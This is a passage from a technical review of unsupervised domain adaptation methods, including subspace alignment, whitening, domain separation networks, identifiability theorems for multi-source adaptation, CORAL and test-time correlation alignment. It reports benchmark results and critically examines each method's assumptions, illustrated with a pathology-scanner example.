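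4. Adjust the scales and offsets in the network's normalisation layers to minimise

loss = ½ Σ_d α_d [ (μ_d² + λ_d) / σ_d² + (μ_d² + σ_d²) / λ_d − 2 ]

Each bracket is twice the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the source and target Gaussians for that coordinate. The factor α_d = 1 + |w · v_d|, where w contains the weights of the final linear layer, gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction.

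This method comes closest to the remedy Eastwood and colleagues suggested. The source coordinates are exactly uncorrelated, and the developer obtains them without retraining the source model, so the method keeps one of Feature Restoration's main advantages.

Adachi and colleagues compared SSA with Feature Restoration on four tasks. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

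| Source and target | No adaptation | Feature Restoration | SSA | Training with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Head angle, one gender to the other | 0.71 | −0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| House prices, inland to coastal California | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Age from faces, clean to corrupted images | −0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | (varies by corruption) |

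Feature Restoration made predictions worse on three of the tasks. The exception was the corrupted faces, the only task that clearly resembles a measurement shift, where SSA's advantage was only 0.03. SSA's larger gains therefore come mostly from shifts that Feature Restoration was not meant to handle.

An ablation replaced the principal components with the 100 original features that varied most. On head angles, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.67, below the score without adaptation. The choice of coordinates therefore matters, but the ablation does not show why, since principal components both remove correlations and concentrate the variation in fewer coordinates. Comparing them with rotated coordinates in the same subspace would separate the two effects, because rotation would reintroduce the correlations.

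### Why uncorrelated coordinates may not be enough

Adachi and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the coordinates as independent because they are uncorrelated and close to Gaussian. This would be valid if the coordinates were jointly Gaussian, but checking each coordinate separately cannot establish that they are. For example, let z₁ be a standard Gaussian, and let z₂ equal z₁ or −z₁ depending on a fair coin toss. Both are exactly Gaussian and their correlation is zero, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value.

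Adachi and colleagues use the central limit theorem to justify treating each coordinate as Gaussian, since each is a sum over many original features. However, the theorem requires the terms of the sum to be close to independent, which is doubtful when 2,041 features span only 76 dimensions. The histograms of a few coordinates did look roughly Gaussian, which supports the KL formula for single coordinates but does not show that they are independent of one another.

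Another difficulty is that SSA's principal components come from the source and may be correlated in the target. Suppose two components have variances 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated at the first hospital. At the second, the variances are the same, but the correlation is 0.6. Every statistic SSA stores still matches, so its loss is zero and adaptation changes nothing. But if the model predicts the sum of the two coordinates, the variance of its predictions rises from 5 to 7.4. Detecting the change would also require the target covariances, which are used by methods that directly match dependence.

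### Whitening each domain separately

Whitening layers remove correlations from the target as well as the source. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives features zero mean, unit variance and no correlations:

ẑ = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Whitening decorrelates features by subtracting their mean μ and multiplying the result by a matrix W, which is computed from their covariance matrix Σ. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) states that a transformation computed on the source will not decorrelate target features. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Feature-Whitening and Consensus Loss* (2019), Roy, Siarohin and colleagues therefore compute μ and W separately for each domain, inside several layers of the network. They do this to align the domains, which then have the same mean and covariance.

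To cope with small batches, Roy and colleagues divide the features into groups and whiten each group separately, which leaves correlations between groups. With one feature per group, the layer reduces to separate batch normalisation for each domain, much like AdaBN.

Complete whitening does not solve the rotation problem from the previous section, because rotated white features are still white. Suppose two source features are already white, and a new scanner adds half of the second feature to the first. Whitening the target by the Cholesky method, which Roy and colleagues use, gives features with the right covariance, but they are rotated by about 27 degrees from the source features. A classifier that relies on one source feature therefore receives a mixture of both. Roy and colleagues also train the network on source labels and reward confident, consistent predictions on target images, which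 may favour a better rotation but does not guarantee the right one.

The 2015 paper even said that whitening both domains does not work. Roy and colleagues whitened both and still improved on earlier methods in most of their experiments. Their network can adjust to the whitening layers because it learns its features with them in place, but the consistency loss also contributes to the results.

*WhiteCon* (Sim and Kim, 2026) extends domain-specific whitening to regression with a few labelled target samples. Sim and Kim argue that whitening reduces the variance of the regression coefficients, because the usual formula σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ becomes σ²I when the features are white. This argument is weak on its own, since ordinary least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the features. If whitening helps here, it is more likely because it improves alignment or makes training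 easier.

Whitening can also remove useful information. *RobustNet* (2021), a method for recognising objects in street scenes from unseen domains, whitens features within each image to remove its style. According to the paper, removing every correlation may blur object boundaries and make classes harder to tell apart, because the covariances within an image encode its content as well as its style. *RobustNet* therefore tries to remove only the correlations that encode style. Whitening could also discard useful information from tissue slides, where large nuclei and crowded cells may indicate tumour only when they occur in the same places.

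## Separating shared factors from domain-specific factors

A tumour both enlarges nuclei and crowds cells together, so these two features depend on each other at every hospital. The scanner's colour cast depends on neither. A method can put the tissue features in one block and the scanner's effects in another, and preserve the dependence within each block instead of making every feature independent.

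Write z_c for the shared block, whose distribution is the same in every domain, and z_s for the domain-specific block. The total correlation of the whole vector then has three parts:

TC(z) = TC(z_c) + TC(z_s) + I(z_c ; z_s)

Block separation only has to remove the last part, the mutual information between the blocks. TC(z_c) can stay large, so matching the shared features one at a time still does not guarantee that their joint distribution matches. Many methods of this kind therefore align the shared block as a whole, as DANN does with all its features.

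### Domain Separation Networks

Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues introduced this design in 2016 as Domain Separation Networks (DSN). A shared encoder computes z_c for images from either domain, and each domain has a private encoder that computes z_s. A decoder rebuilds the image from both blocks, while the classifier receives only z_c. DANN can make its features match across domains by discarding information about the image. DSN's reconstruction error penalises this, because the two blocks together must contain enough information to rebuild the image.

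The loss has four terms, with adjustable weights:

loss = classification error + reconstruction error + domain-matching loss + difference loss

The difference loss discourages the two blocks from storing the same information. Li, Bertino and colleagues (2023), in *Maximal Domain Independent Representations Improve Transfer Learning*, give it as

difference loss = ‖ z_c · z_s ‖² on source images + ‖ z_c · z_s ‖² on target images

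It is zero when the blocks are orthogonal. This is a linear condition, so, like zero correlation, it does not make the blocks independent.

Li and colleagues also describe a solution that satisfies all four terms but predicts target labels no better than chance. For source images, z_c contains the correct label, and for target images it contains an arbitrary one, with each label as common as in the source. Everything else about the image goes into z_s. The distributions of z_c then match, the classifier makes no errors on the source, and the decoder can rebuild every image. Even full independence between the blocks would not exclude this solution, because z_s could contain everything about a target image except its arbitrary label. Again, matching p(z) across domains does not ensure that p(z, y) matches.

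### Making the domain-specific block small

MaxDIRep, the alternative that Li and colleagues propose, replaces the difference loss with the KL term of a VAE, applied only to the domain-specific block:

KL( q(z_s | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

Storing information in z_s is now penalised, so training moves whatever the domains have in common into z_c. After training on simple images, z_s often contained one bit of information or less, about enough to identify the domain. Another version therefore used the domain label itself as z_s. Flipping that label while keeping z_c fixed made the decoder produce images that looked as if they came from the other domain.

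The main test used small pictures of clothing as the source and the same kind of pictures turned upside down as the target. Each picture had an extra input that gave the correct class in the source, but either the next class in the list or a random one in the target. A classifier that relied on this input would fail in the target. The table gives target accuracy.

| Extra input in the target | No adaptation | DANN | DSN | MaxDIRep | Training with target labels |
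|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 66.9% | 88.1% |
| Points to next class | 11.7% | 58.0% | 63.6% | 66.8% | 99.8% |
| Points to random class | 13.8% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 61.6% | 87.9% |

DSN and MaxDIRep performed equally well without the misleading input, but MaxDIRep scored three to five points higher with it. On Office-31, MaxDIRep reached 73.8% when adapting from camera photographs to shop pictures, compared with 67.2% for DSN.

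In a second experiment, Li and colleagues disturbed each method during training, then removed the disturbance and let training finish. With a KL penalty on z_c as the disturbance, DSN's accuracy without the extra input fell from 66.8% to 32.6%. With a reversed difference loss, MaxDIRep's fell only from 66.9% to 65.5%. They conclude that DSN can settle in poor solutions that MaxDIRep avoids. However, the KL penalty on z_c erases the information the classifier uses, while the reversed difference loss does not, so applying the same KL penalty to MaxDIRep's shared block would have been a fairer comparison.

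Keeping the domain-specific block small prevents the model from storing too much information there, but it does not prevent the rearrangements described earlier. If the shared encoder swaps the codes of tumours and healthy tissue in the target domain, the decoder can undo the swap and reconstruct the input perfectly using a single bit in z_s that indicates the domain.

### Penalising mutual information between blocks

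Peng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Agnostic Learning with Disentangled Representations*, penalise dependence between the blocks directly. Their method, DADA, divides the features into three blocks: domain-invariant (f_di), domain-specific (f_ds) and class-irrelevant (f_ci), such as background. One network tries to predict the domain from f_di and another tries to predict the class from f_ci, and training makes both fail. The method also minimises

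I( f_di ; f_ds ) + I( f_di ; f_ci )

To estimate each term, DADA trains a network T that scores pairs of blocks:

I(X ; Z) ≈ E[ T(x, z) ] over real pairs − log E[ exp T(x, z) ] over shuffled pairs

Shuffling combines blocks from different images, as FactorVAE does with single features. With unlimited data, the formula gives the true mutual information for the best possible T and a lower value for any other T. The encoder can therefore reduce the estimate by producing dependence that T fails to detect.

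Peng and colleagues tested DADA on five digit datasets. They used each dataset in turn as the labelled source and combined the other four into one unlabelled mixture. DADA averaged 62.3% accuracy and outperformed the methods they compared it with. They built up the method in four steps, adding class separation, domain separation, feature-length normalisation and reconstruction. The normalisation alone added about three points. No step isolates the mutual-information penalty, so these results do not show how much the penalty contributes.

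### Splitting features with a normalising flow

A simpler way to make two blocks is to assign some of a network's existing features to each. He, Xiao and colleagues, in *Independent Feature Decomposition and Instance Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2023, argue that this fails because the features are dependent and each mixes shared with domain-specific information. Their method, IndUDA, first maps the features f to new coordinates with a normalising flow, which is invertible and so loses nothing. Training then alternates between the flow and the feature extractor:

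1. Put the half of the channels that most affect the classifier's output in z_c and the rest in z_s.
2. Pair source images with target images that seem to show the same class, exchange their z_c blocks and map the results back to ordinary features f̃.
3. Train the flow to make the exchanged features resemble the originals.
4. Replace z_s with random noise, map back again, and train the feature extractor to produce features like these.

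With S for source and T for target, the flow's loss is

D( f^S , f̃^S ) + D( f^T , f̃^T ) + D( z_c^S , z_c^T )

where D compares distributions class by class. If D detected every difference, the first term would be zero only when

p_S( z_c , z_s | y ) = p_T( z_c | y ) · p_S( z_s | y )

The exchange therefore tests whether the blocks are independent within each class, and whether z_c has the same distribution in both domains. It does not require independence across all images. The exchange also relies on guessed target labels, though the method uses only the confident ones.

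On Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of object shown in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, IndUDA averaged 74.3% accuracy when adapting from one style to another, compared with 72.6% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 72.7% without the exchange loss and to 73.5% when an ordinary encoder and decoder replaced the flow, so exact invertibility made only a small difference. He and colleagues did not report any measure of dependence between the blocks.

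### A model in which the factors can be recovered

None of these designs comes with a proof that it finds the right blocks. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, provide one for data from several domains. Their method, iMSDA, assumes that images arise as follows, with u standing for the domain:

1. Nature draws the shared factors z_c from a distribution that is the same in every domain.
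2. It draws a generic version z̃_s of the changing factors, also from a common distribution.
3. Each domain transforms the generic factors one at a time, z_s = f_u(z̃_s), with a monotonic function for each factor.
4. A smooth, invertible function g, common to all domains, produces the image x = g(z_c, z_s).

In the tumour example, z_s could be the recorded darkness of a nucleus, and z̃_s its darkness relative to other nuclei scanned on the same machine. The label depends on z_c and z̃_s in the same way in every domain, so relative darkness can help with the diagnosis. DSN and MaxDIRep, by contrast, exclude the whole domain-specific block from the classifier's input.

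The proof requires four further conditions:

- The factors have a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
- Within each domain, all the factors are independent, including those in z_c.
- The n_s changing factors vary in enough different ways across at least 2n_s + 1 domains.
- Any set of factor values that restricts z_s differs in probability between at least two domains.

A model that fits the images of every domain perfectly then recovers each changing factor in z_s, up to the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each. It recovers the shared factors only as a block, so each learned shared feature may mix several true shared factors but contains nothing from z_s. The impossibility results for unsupervised disentanglement do not apply, because the model is given the domain of each image.

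### Where the number of domains comes from

The number 2n_s + 1 comes from counting unknowns. Let ẑ be the learned factors and let q_i(z_i, u) be the log density of true factor i in domain u. Both sets of factors are independent within a domain, so their log densities are sums:

Σ_i q_i(z_i, u) + log |J| = Σ_i q̂_i(ẑ_i, u)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the true factors with respect to the learned ones. Differentiate both sides with respect to two different learned factors, ẑ_k and ẑ_l. The right side becomes zero, because each of its terms involves only one learned factor. Then subtract the equation for one reference domain from the equation for another. The term with J is the same in both and cancels, as do the terms for the shared factors. What remains is

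Σ_i [ Δq_i″ · (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l) + Δq_i′ · ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_k∂ẑ_l ] = 0

where the sum covers only the changing factors and Δ is the difference between the two domains. Each changing factor contributes two unknowns, a product of first derivatives and a mixed second derivative. With 2n_s equations that are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. If the product is zero for every pair k and l, each true factor depends on only one learned factor.

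For n_s = 4, there are eight unknowns, so identifying them takes eight equations and therefore eight domains plus the reference, or nine in all. The target counts as one of the nine because this step uses no labels. PACS and Office-Home have four domains each, which is enough for only one changing factor, but Kong and colleagues set n_s = 4 on both.

The condition also restricts how the domains differ. Suppose one factor changes across domains and is Gaussian in each, with mean μ and variance σ². The condition then requires that the points (1/σ², μ/σ²) for three domains not lie on a straight line. Three scanners that differ only in the factor's mean, or only in its variance when the mean is zero, fail the condition. It is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier scanner example, a change in variance between two scanners was enough to rule out the 45-degree mixtures.

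An experiment on artificial data supports the need for several domains. With two shared and two changing factors, the theorem requires five domains. Kong and colleagues measured recovery with the average of two scores, each of which is 1 when recovery is perfect. The average was 0.63 with three domains, 0.77 with five, 0.87 with seven and 0.88 with nine. Recovery was not near-perfect with the required five domains, even though the data satisfied the model.

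### From recovered factors to target labels

Once the model has recovered the blocks, it can undo each domain's transformation f_u to obtain z̃_s. A classifier trained on source labels then learns p(y | z_c, z̃_s), which is the same in the target. Together with the target images, this gives the target's joint distribution of images and labels:

p_T(x, y) = ∫∫ p_T(x, z_c, z̃_s) · p(y | z_c, z̃_s) dz_c dz̃_s

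The second gap, between p(z) and p(z, y), closes only because the model assumes a common labelling rule.

Undoing f_u is a form of per-feature alignment that transforms each changing factor separately so that its distribution in every domain matches that of z̃_s. Because the factors are independent within the source and within the target, matching the marginals also matches the joint feature distribution, which is what Eastwood and colleagues wanted from disentanglement. Restricting f_u to monotonic functions also limits how values can be rearranged. If f_u must be increasing, each value keeps its rank, which rules out reversing a feature's order.

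The comparison with Feature Restoration is limited because iMSDA trains on source and target images together. A hospital that cannot share its slides could not use iMSDA in this form.

### Independence within a domain and in pooled data

iMSDA assumes independence within each domain. This neither implies independence in a data set that combines several domains nor follows from it.

In the first invented example, two binary features are always equal at one hospital and always different at the other. If we pool equal numbers of patches from each hospital, all four combinations are equally common, so the features are independent in the pooled data, although one still determines the other within each hospital.

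Pooling data can also create a correlation that is absent at each hospital. Suppose nucleus darkness and background darkness are independent at both hospitals, each with variance 1. Both have mean 0 on the first hospital's scanner and mean 2 on the second's. If the hospitals contribute equal amounts of data, each feature has variance 2 in the pooled data and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. A dark nucleus makes the second scanner more likely, which in turn makes a dark background more likely.

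In the iMSDA model, pooling the domains creates dependence only among the changing factors. The shared block stays independent of them because its distribution is the same in every domain. A FactorVAE trained on pooled slides would still penalise the true representation whenever two or more factors change together. Per-feature alignment requires features to be independent within the source and within the target. Total correlation estimated on pooled data could be low even when features are dependent within a domain, or high even when they are independent within both.

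Independence within each domain is also a strong assumption, and it fails for nuclear size and cell density.

### Fewer domains for a weaker guarantee

*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of domains required by recovering only the block that contains all the changing factors, rather than each factor separately. Each true changing factor is then a function of the learned block ẑ_s and does not depend on the learned shared block ẑ_c.

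This removes half the unknowns. A learned shared feature has the same distribution in every domain, so one derivative and one subtraction are enough to give

Σ_i Δq_i′ · ∂z_i/∂ẑ_c = 0

The theorem has one unknown for each changing factor, so it requires n_s + 1 domains, where n_s is the number of changing factors. Li and colleagues also describe this requirement as n + 1, where n is the number of latent variables. Four changing factors therefore require five domains instead of nine. In a simulation with two changing factors, where the theorem requires three domains, a classifier averaged 99.8% in the target domain with five domains and 59.8% with two.

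The weaker guarantee is enough to separate scanner effects from tissue, but not to align the changing factors one at a time, because each learned feature in the recovered block may mix several factors. As in the earlier example of size and stain strength, such mixtures can become correlated when the scanner changes.

The full model, SIG, also lets the mix of classes change between domains, which iMSDA does not. SIG divides the factors into four groups according to whether they vary with the domain, the label, both or neither. The factors must be independent within each combination of domain and label. The theorem's requirement then applies to the number of these combinations instead of the number of domains, which appears to greatly reduce how many domains are needed. PACS, for example, has four domains and seven classes, which give 28 combinations.

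Class labels help most with factors that depend on both domain and class, and less with factors that vary only with the domain. A scanner's colour cast, for example, has the same distribution for every class, so the seven classes provide seven copies of the same information. The linear-independence condition can hold only if there are more domains than such factors, so four domains allow at most three. Counting a combination of the target domain and a class also requires target labels, which SIG has to estimate.

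SIG trains a VAE and a classifier, and adds a loss that brings the average shared features of each class closer across domains. This loss gives more weight to classes that seem common in the target and to confident predictions. Li and colleagues call the independence assumption a limitation and say future work should relax it.

### Allowing dependent factors and changing class proportions

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumptions that factors are independent and that class proportions are the same in every domain. It assumes only that the factors and the label form a causal graph without loops, and that this graph is the same in every domain. The strength and form of each causal effect may change between domains. Factors such as nuclear size and cell density may therefore depend on each other.

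The obvious block to recover is the label's Markov blanket, the smallest set of factors that contains all the information about the label. It consists of the label's direct causes (parents), its direct effects (children), and the other direct causes of those effects (spouses). If tumours and inflammation both enlarge nuclei, nuclear size is a child of the tumour label and inflammation is a spouse.

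Ng and colleagues prove that data from enough domains identify the label's Markov blanket as a whole. This is not enough to predict labels in the target domain, because the same change in a feature can mean different things depending on whether the feature is a cause or an effect of the label.

Suppose a binary feature is high in 80% of tumour patches and 40% of healthy ones, and half the source patches contain tumour. The feature is then high in 60% of source patches. It is high in only 44% of the unlabelled target patches.

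| Role of the feature | What stays the same in the target | Share of tumour patches | Chance of tumour when the feature is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child (effect of the label) | How often each class has a high value | 10% | 18% |
| Parent (cause of the label) | Chance of tumour at each value | 43% | 67% |

If the feature is a child of the label, the rate of high values in the target domain is 0.8π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.44, where π is the share of tumour patches, so π = 0.1. If it is a parent, the chance of tumour remains 67% for a high value and 25% for a low one, so 43% of target patches are tumour. Both explanations fit the source labels and the unlabelled target data, and a representation that mixes parents and children gives no way to choose between them.

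Dividing the blanket solves this, because each part enters the prediction differently:

p_T(y | x) ∝ p_T(z_ch | y, z_sps) · p_T(y | z_pa)

Here z_pa, z_ch and z_sps are the parents, children and spouses. The formula still holds if the learned version of each group is an invertible mixture of its true factors, so it requires neither axis alignment nor independence within a group.

### What the new assumptions cost

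Without independence, the mixed derivative in the proof has an extra unknown for every pair of factors that remain directly dependent. The theorem therefore requires 2n + |M| + 1 domains, where n is the number of all factors, not just those that change, and |M| is the number of directly dependent pairs. The table compares the three theorems for a model with 64 factors, 4 of which change, as in iMSDA's setup for PACS.

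| Theorem | Independence required | Domains required | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMSDA | All factors, within each domain | 9 | Each changing factor, and the shared block |
| Subspace identification | All factors, within each domain | 5 | The changing block |
| Ng and colleagues | None | At least 129 | Parents, children and spouses, each as a block |

The theorem also restricts the structure of the graph. Ng and colleagues link two variables if they remain dependent once all the others are known. A factor is an "intimate neighbour" of another if it is linked to that factor and to everything else that factor is linked to. The theorem requires all intimate neighbours of a parent to be parents, and likewise for children and spouses.

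This assumption, which they call mild, excludes the simplest case of a child with a spouse. If nuclear size is linked only to the tumour label and inflammation, then inflammation is its intimate neighbour, because inflammation is also linked to the label. Nuclear size and inflammation belong to different groups, so the theorem does not cover them. To satisfy the condition, each would need a link to another factor that the other is not linked to.

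Predicting target labels requires two more assumptions. First, the effect of the label on its children must change in only a limited number of ways, and there must be enough source domains to reveal them. Second, the distributions for different classes must be linearly independent, so that unlabelled target data can be explained as a mixture of classes in only one way. Ng and colleagues do not specify how many source domains this step needs.

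### Benchmark results

All three groups tested their methods by treating each domain in turn as the unlabelled target and the rest as labelled sources. DomainNet contains images of objects in six styles.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 76.6% | 68.8% | 40.6% |
| iMSDA | 93.5% | 76.2% | 47.5% |
| SIG (subspace identification) | 93.9% | 77.8% | 53.0% |
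| Ng and colleagues | 93.7% | 77.3% | not reported |

On average, all three beat the earlier methods they were compared with, including T-SVDNet, which reached 91.3% on PACS. The three methods' scores differ only slightly on PACS and Office-Home. Ng and colleagues did not compare their method with SIG, whose published scores are slightly higher.

The ablation suggests that separating the factors was not the main source of iMSDA's gains. iMSDA adds two losses to an ordinary classifier: an entropy loss that rewards confident predictions on target images, and a VAE loss that separates the factors and aligns the domains.

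| Loss | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 82.1% | 67.2% |
| With entropy loss | 92.0% | 75.8% |
| With entropy and VAE losses | 93.5% | 76.2% |

The entropy loss accounts for 9.9 of the 11.4 points gained on PACS and 8.6 of the 9.0 gained on Office-Home. The number of changing factors had little clear effect on PACS accuracy, which was 92.7% with two, 93.5% with four and 92.1% with eight. The results for two and eight varied considerably between runs.

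SIG's 5.5-point lead over iMSDA on DomainNet is also hard to attribute to its theorem, because Li and colleagues added an attention module and a separate alignment method to their network for that data set. Removing all the VAE losses from Ng and colleagues' method reduced its accuracy on Office-Home from 77.3% to 75.9%, so most of its gain over source training did not depend on those losses.

These benchmarks have too few domains to test the guarantees at the model sizes the methods use. Camelyon17 would be a better test for a small model, since its five hospitals are enough domains for iMSDA's guarantee to cover two changing factors, provided the hospitals differ in the ways the guarantee requires.

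## Matching the dependence between features directly

We can match the dependence between features such as nuclear size and cell density across domains, along with their marginals, instead of training a model to make the features independent. Methods range from matching covariances, which capture only linear dependence, to matching the whole joint distribution p(z).

### Covariances

CORAL (correlation alignment) transforms the source features so that their covariance matrix matches the target's, then trains a classifier on them. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* introduced it with an illustration in which every feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, but the correlations between features differ across domains.

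Write C_S and C_T for the two covariance matrices. The method then has three steps:

1. Multiply the source features by C_S^(−1/2), which removes their correlations.
2. Multiply the result by C_T^(1/2), which gives the features the target's variances and correlations.
3. Train a classifier on the transformed source features and their labels, and apply it to the target features as they are.

CORAL first adds the identity matrix to both covariance matrices so that they always have inverses. With D features, each matrix has about D²/2 distinct numbers. The transformation took less than a minute on a laptop with 4,096 features.

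The rotation problem remains, because applying any rotation between steps 1 and 2 would still give the covariance C_T. CORAL's symmetric square roots reduce the rotation in the earlier example to about 14 degrees, from about 27 degrees with Cholesky whitening.

CORAL raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7% on 12 shifts between collections of object pictures, using hand-designed image features. The best competing method reached 45.9%. CORAL's lead over its competitors was much larger on features from a neural network, and the paper suggests this is because such features are more strongly correlated. However, the older methods it cites for this comparison did worse than no adaptation. CORAL's gain over no adaptation was between 1.8 and 6.5 points on the network's features, compared with 8.9 on the hand-designed ones, although the tasks also differed.

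*Covariance-aware Scoring* (Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that covariance matters more for some features than for others. Its method accounts for covariance when comparing an image's features with each class. The gain was largest where the features varied much more in some directions than in others, and it vanished as the variation became equal in all directions. Correlation can make the variation unequal, but so can different variances among uncorrelated features.

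### Estimating the source covariance from target images

Step 3 of CORAL needs labelled source features, which a hospital may be unable to share. Transforming the target features to have the source's covariance instead would require only C_S and the old classifier, but this did worse in CORAL's experiments.

You, Lu and Huang (2025), in *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, nevertheless adapt in this direction, and they do so without C_S. Their method, LinearTCA, estimates it from the target images that the model classifies most confidently:

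1. Run the target images through the unchanged network and keep the k feature vectors with the most confident predictions.
2. Compute the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of these vectors, as substitutes for the source's.
3. Find a matrix W that brings WᵀΣ_T W close to Σ̂, where Σ_T is the covariance of all target features.
4. Replace each target vector z with (z − μ_T)W + μ̂, where μ_T is the target mean, and pass it to the old classifier.

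If Σ_T has an inverse, W = Σ_T^(−1/2) Σ̂^(1/2) gives an exact match. The paper's formula generally does not, but in their experiments You et al. found W by gradient descent instead.

They also prove a bound. Leaving out sampling terms, it reads:

target error ≤ lowest possible target error + constant × √( ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + ‖Σ_S − Σ_T‖² ) + 2γ

Here γ plays the same role as λ* in the first section, so the gap between features and labels remains. The bound also uses only the means and covariances of the feature distributions. These determine a Gaussian distribution but not distributions in general, so two domains can match on both and still differ in ways that affect the error.

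On CIFAR-10-C, the images that the model classified more confidently did have a covariance closer to the source's, and accuracy rose almost linearly as the two covariances got closer. But on Office-Home, the best value of k was only 10. As the paper defines k, Σ̂ then has rank 9 at most, so an exact match would confine the features to at most nine dimensions. Gradient descent can stop well before an exact match, so the gains may not come from recovering the source covariance.

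The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-18. The last three benchmarks contain artificially corrupted photographs. The second column of figures comes from recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, as AdaBN does.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | New batch-norm statistics | LinearTCA | Best competing method | Best method with LinearTCA added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.8% | 82.7% | 83.6% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
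| Office-Home | 62.0% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| DomainNet | 39.1% | 37.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 50.8% | 73.7% | 61.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.0% | 48.4% | 35.0% | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 14.7% | 27.6% | 16.1% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

LinearTCA did better than re-estimating the batch-norm statistics on changes of style, but much worse on corruptions, which are closer to a change of scanner. Batch normalisation corrects every layer and LinearTCA only the last, so these results do not show that marginals matter more than dependence. LinearTCA's main advantage is speed. It added less than 0.1 seconds to a run on CIFAR-10-C, while methods that update the network added nine seconds or more on average.

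Using the real source statistics instead of estimates raised LinearTCA's accuracy on PACS from 83.6% to 84.2%. These statistics take up about half a megabyte for a ResNet-18, so a hospital that can share them has little reason to make the second hospital estimate them.

### How many target images covariances require

*Bridging Modalities via Progressive Re-alignment for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (Li and Feng, 2025) matches only means and variances because covariances are harder to estimate. With n samples from a D-dimensional Gaussian, the expected total squared error scales as D²/n for the covariance matrix and as D/n for the variances. With 512 features, the covariance matrix needs roughly 512 times as many images for the same total error. The matrix has D times as many entries, so the error per entry is similar.

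Inverting the matrix can greatly magnify these errors. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, much as CORAL does. However, matching covariances did better than matching histograms on EMNIST-DA when target images were scarcest, so the number of entries doesn't determine which method needs more data.

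### Projections and the role of the logits

Covariances don't capture nonlinear dependence. The Cramér–Wold theorem (1936) suggests a way to detect it using only one-dimensional distributions. By this theorem, two distributions are identical if their projections have the same distribution in every direction, where the projection of a feature vector z onto a direction w is the weighted sum w · z. Per-feature alignment checks only D directions, one for each of the D features.

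For some distributions, a finite number of directions is enough. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, prove that D(D + 1)/2 suitably chosen directions suffice for elliptical distributions, which include Gaussians, and that this number is optimal. With two features, this makes three directions. The features themselves give the two variances, and their sum gives the covariance:

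Var(z₁ + z₂) = Var(z₁) + Var(z₂) + 2 Cov(z₁, z₂)

With 512 features, the number is 131,328. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (2025) describes a similar result for mixtures of Gaussians, which may model a classifier's features better because each class can form its own cluster.

By this theorem, the logits that Feature Restoration matches add information because each is, apart from a constant, a further projection of the features. Once the variances of the features match, matching the variance of a logit with weights w also matches one weighted sum of covariances:

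Σ_{i<j} w_i w_j Cov(z_i, z_j)

A ResNet-18 has 130,816 such covariances, so 10 logits constrain very few of them, and 100 logits constrain more, but still not many. This fits the earlier ablation, in which dropping the logits reduced accuracy more with 100 classes than with 10, although the 100-class task is also harder.

The logits are still a good choice of projections, because the features affect the classifier's prediction only through them. But the predicted class depends on which logit is largest, and therefore on the logits' joint distribution, which separate histograms of each logit do not determine.

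Sliced Wasserstein distances use random directions instead:

1. Draw a random direction and project the source and target features onto it.
2. Sort the two sets of projected values and average the differences between values of equal rank.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

Sorting works because the Wasserstein distance has a closed form in one dimension, as *Continuous Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Stabilized Representations and Experience Replay* (2024) explains. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Compact Internal Representations* (2024) uses the same kind of average. In the first invented example, two binary features are always equal at the source hospital and always different at the target hospital. Projecting onto either feature gives a distance of zero. Projecting onto the diagonal gives values of 0 or 1.41 at the source and always 0.71 at the target, so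 the distance is 0.71.

Each direction requires only D multiplications per image and a sort, but random directions are inefficient at detecting a change in a few features. With 512 features, a random direction gives each one a weight of about 0.04, so if the correlation between two standardised features rises from 0 to 1, the variance of a typical projection changes by only about 0.4%. Changes that affect many features in the same way are easier to detect.

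A sliced distance normally requires samples of the source features. The first hospital could instead store one histogram for each direction in a fixed set. Each would take as much storage as Feature Restoration's histogram for one feature. Significant-Subspace Alignment already uses principal components as fixed directions.

### Updating only the parts that changed

Lopez-Paz and colleagues model the dependence between features using copulas. Estimating one copula for many variables takes too much data, so they use a vine, which builds the copula for D variables from D(D − 1)/2 copulas of two variables each. They keep only D − 1 of these, chosen to cover the most strongly dependent pairs, and assume the rest carry no dependence. Including more did not significantly improve their results.

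To adapt the model, the method uses a statistical test to compare each marginal and each pairwise copula between the domains. It then uses target data to re-estimate those that changed and keeps the others.

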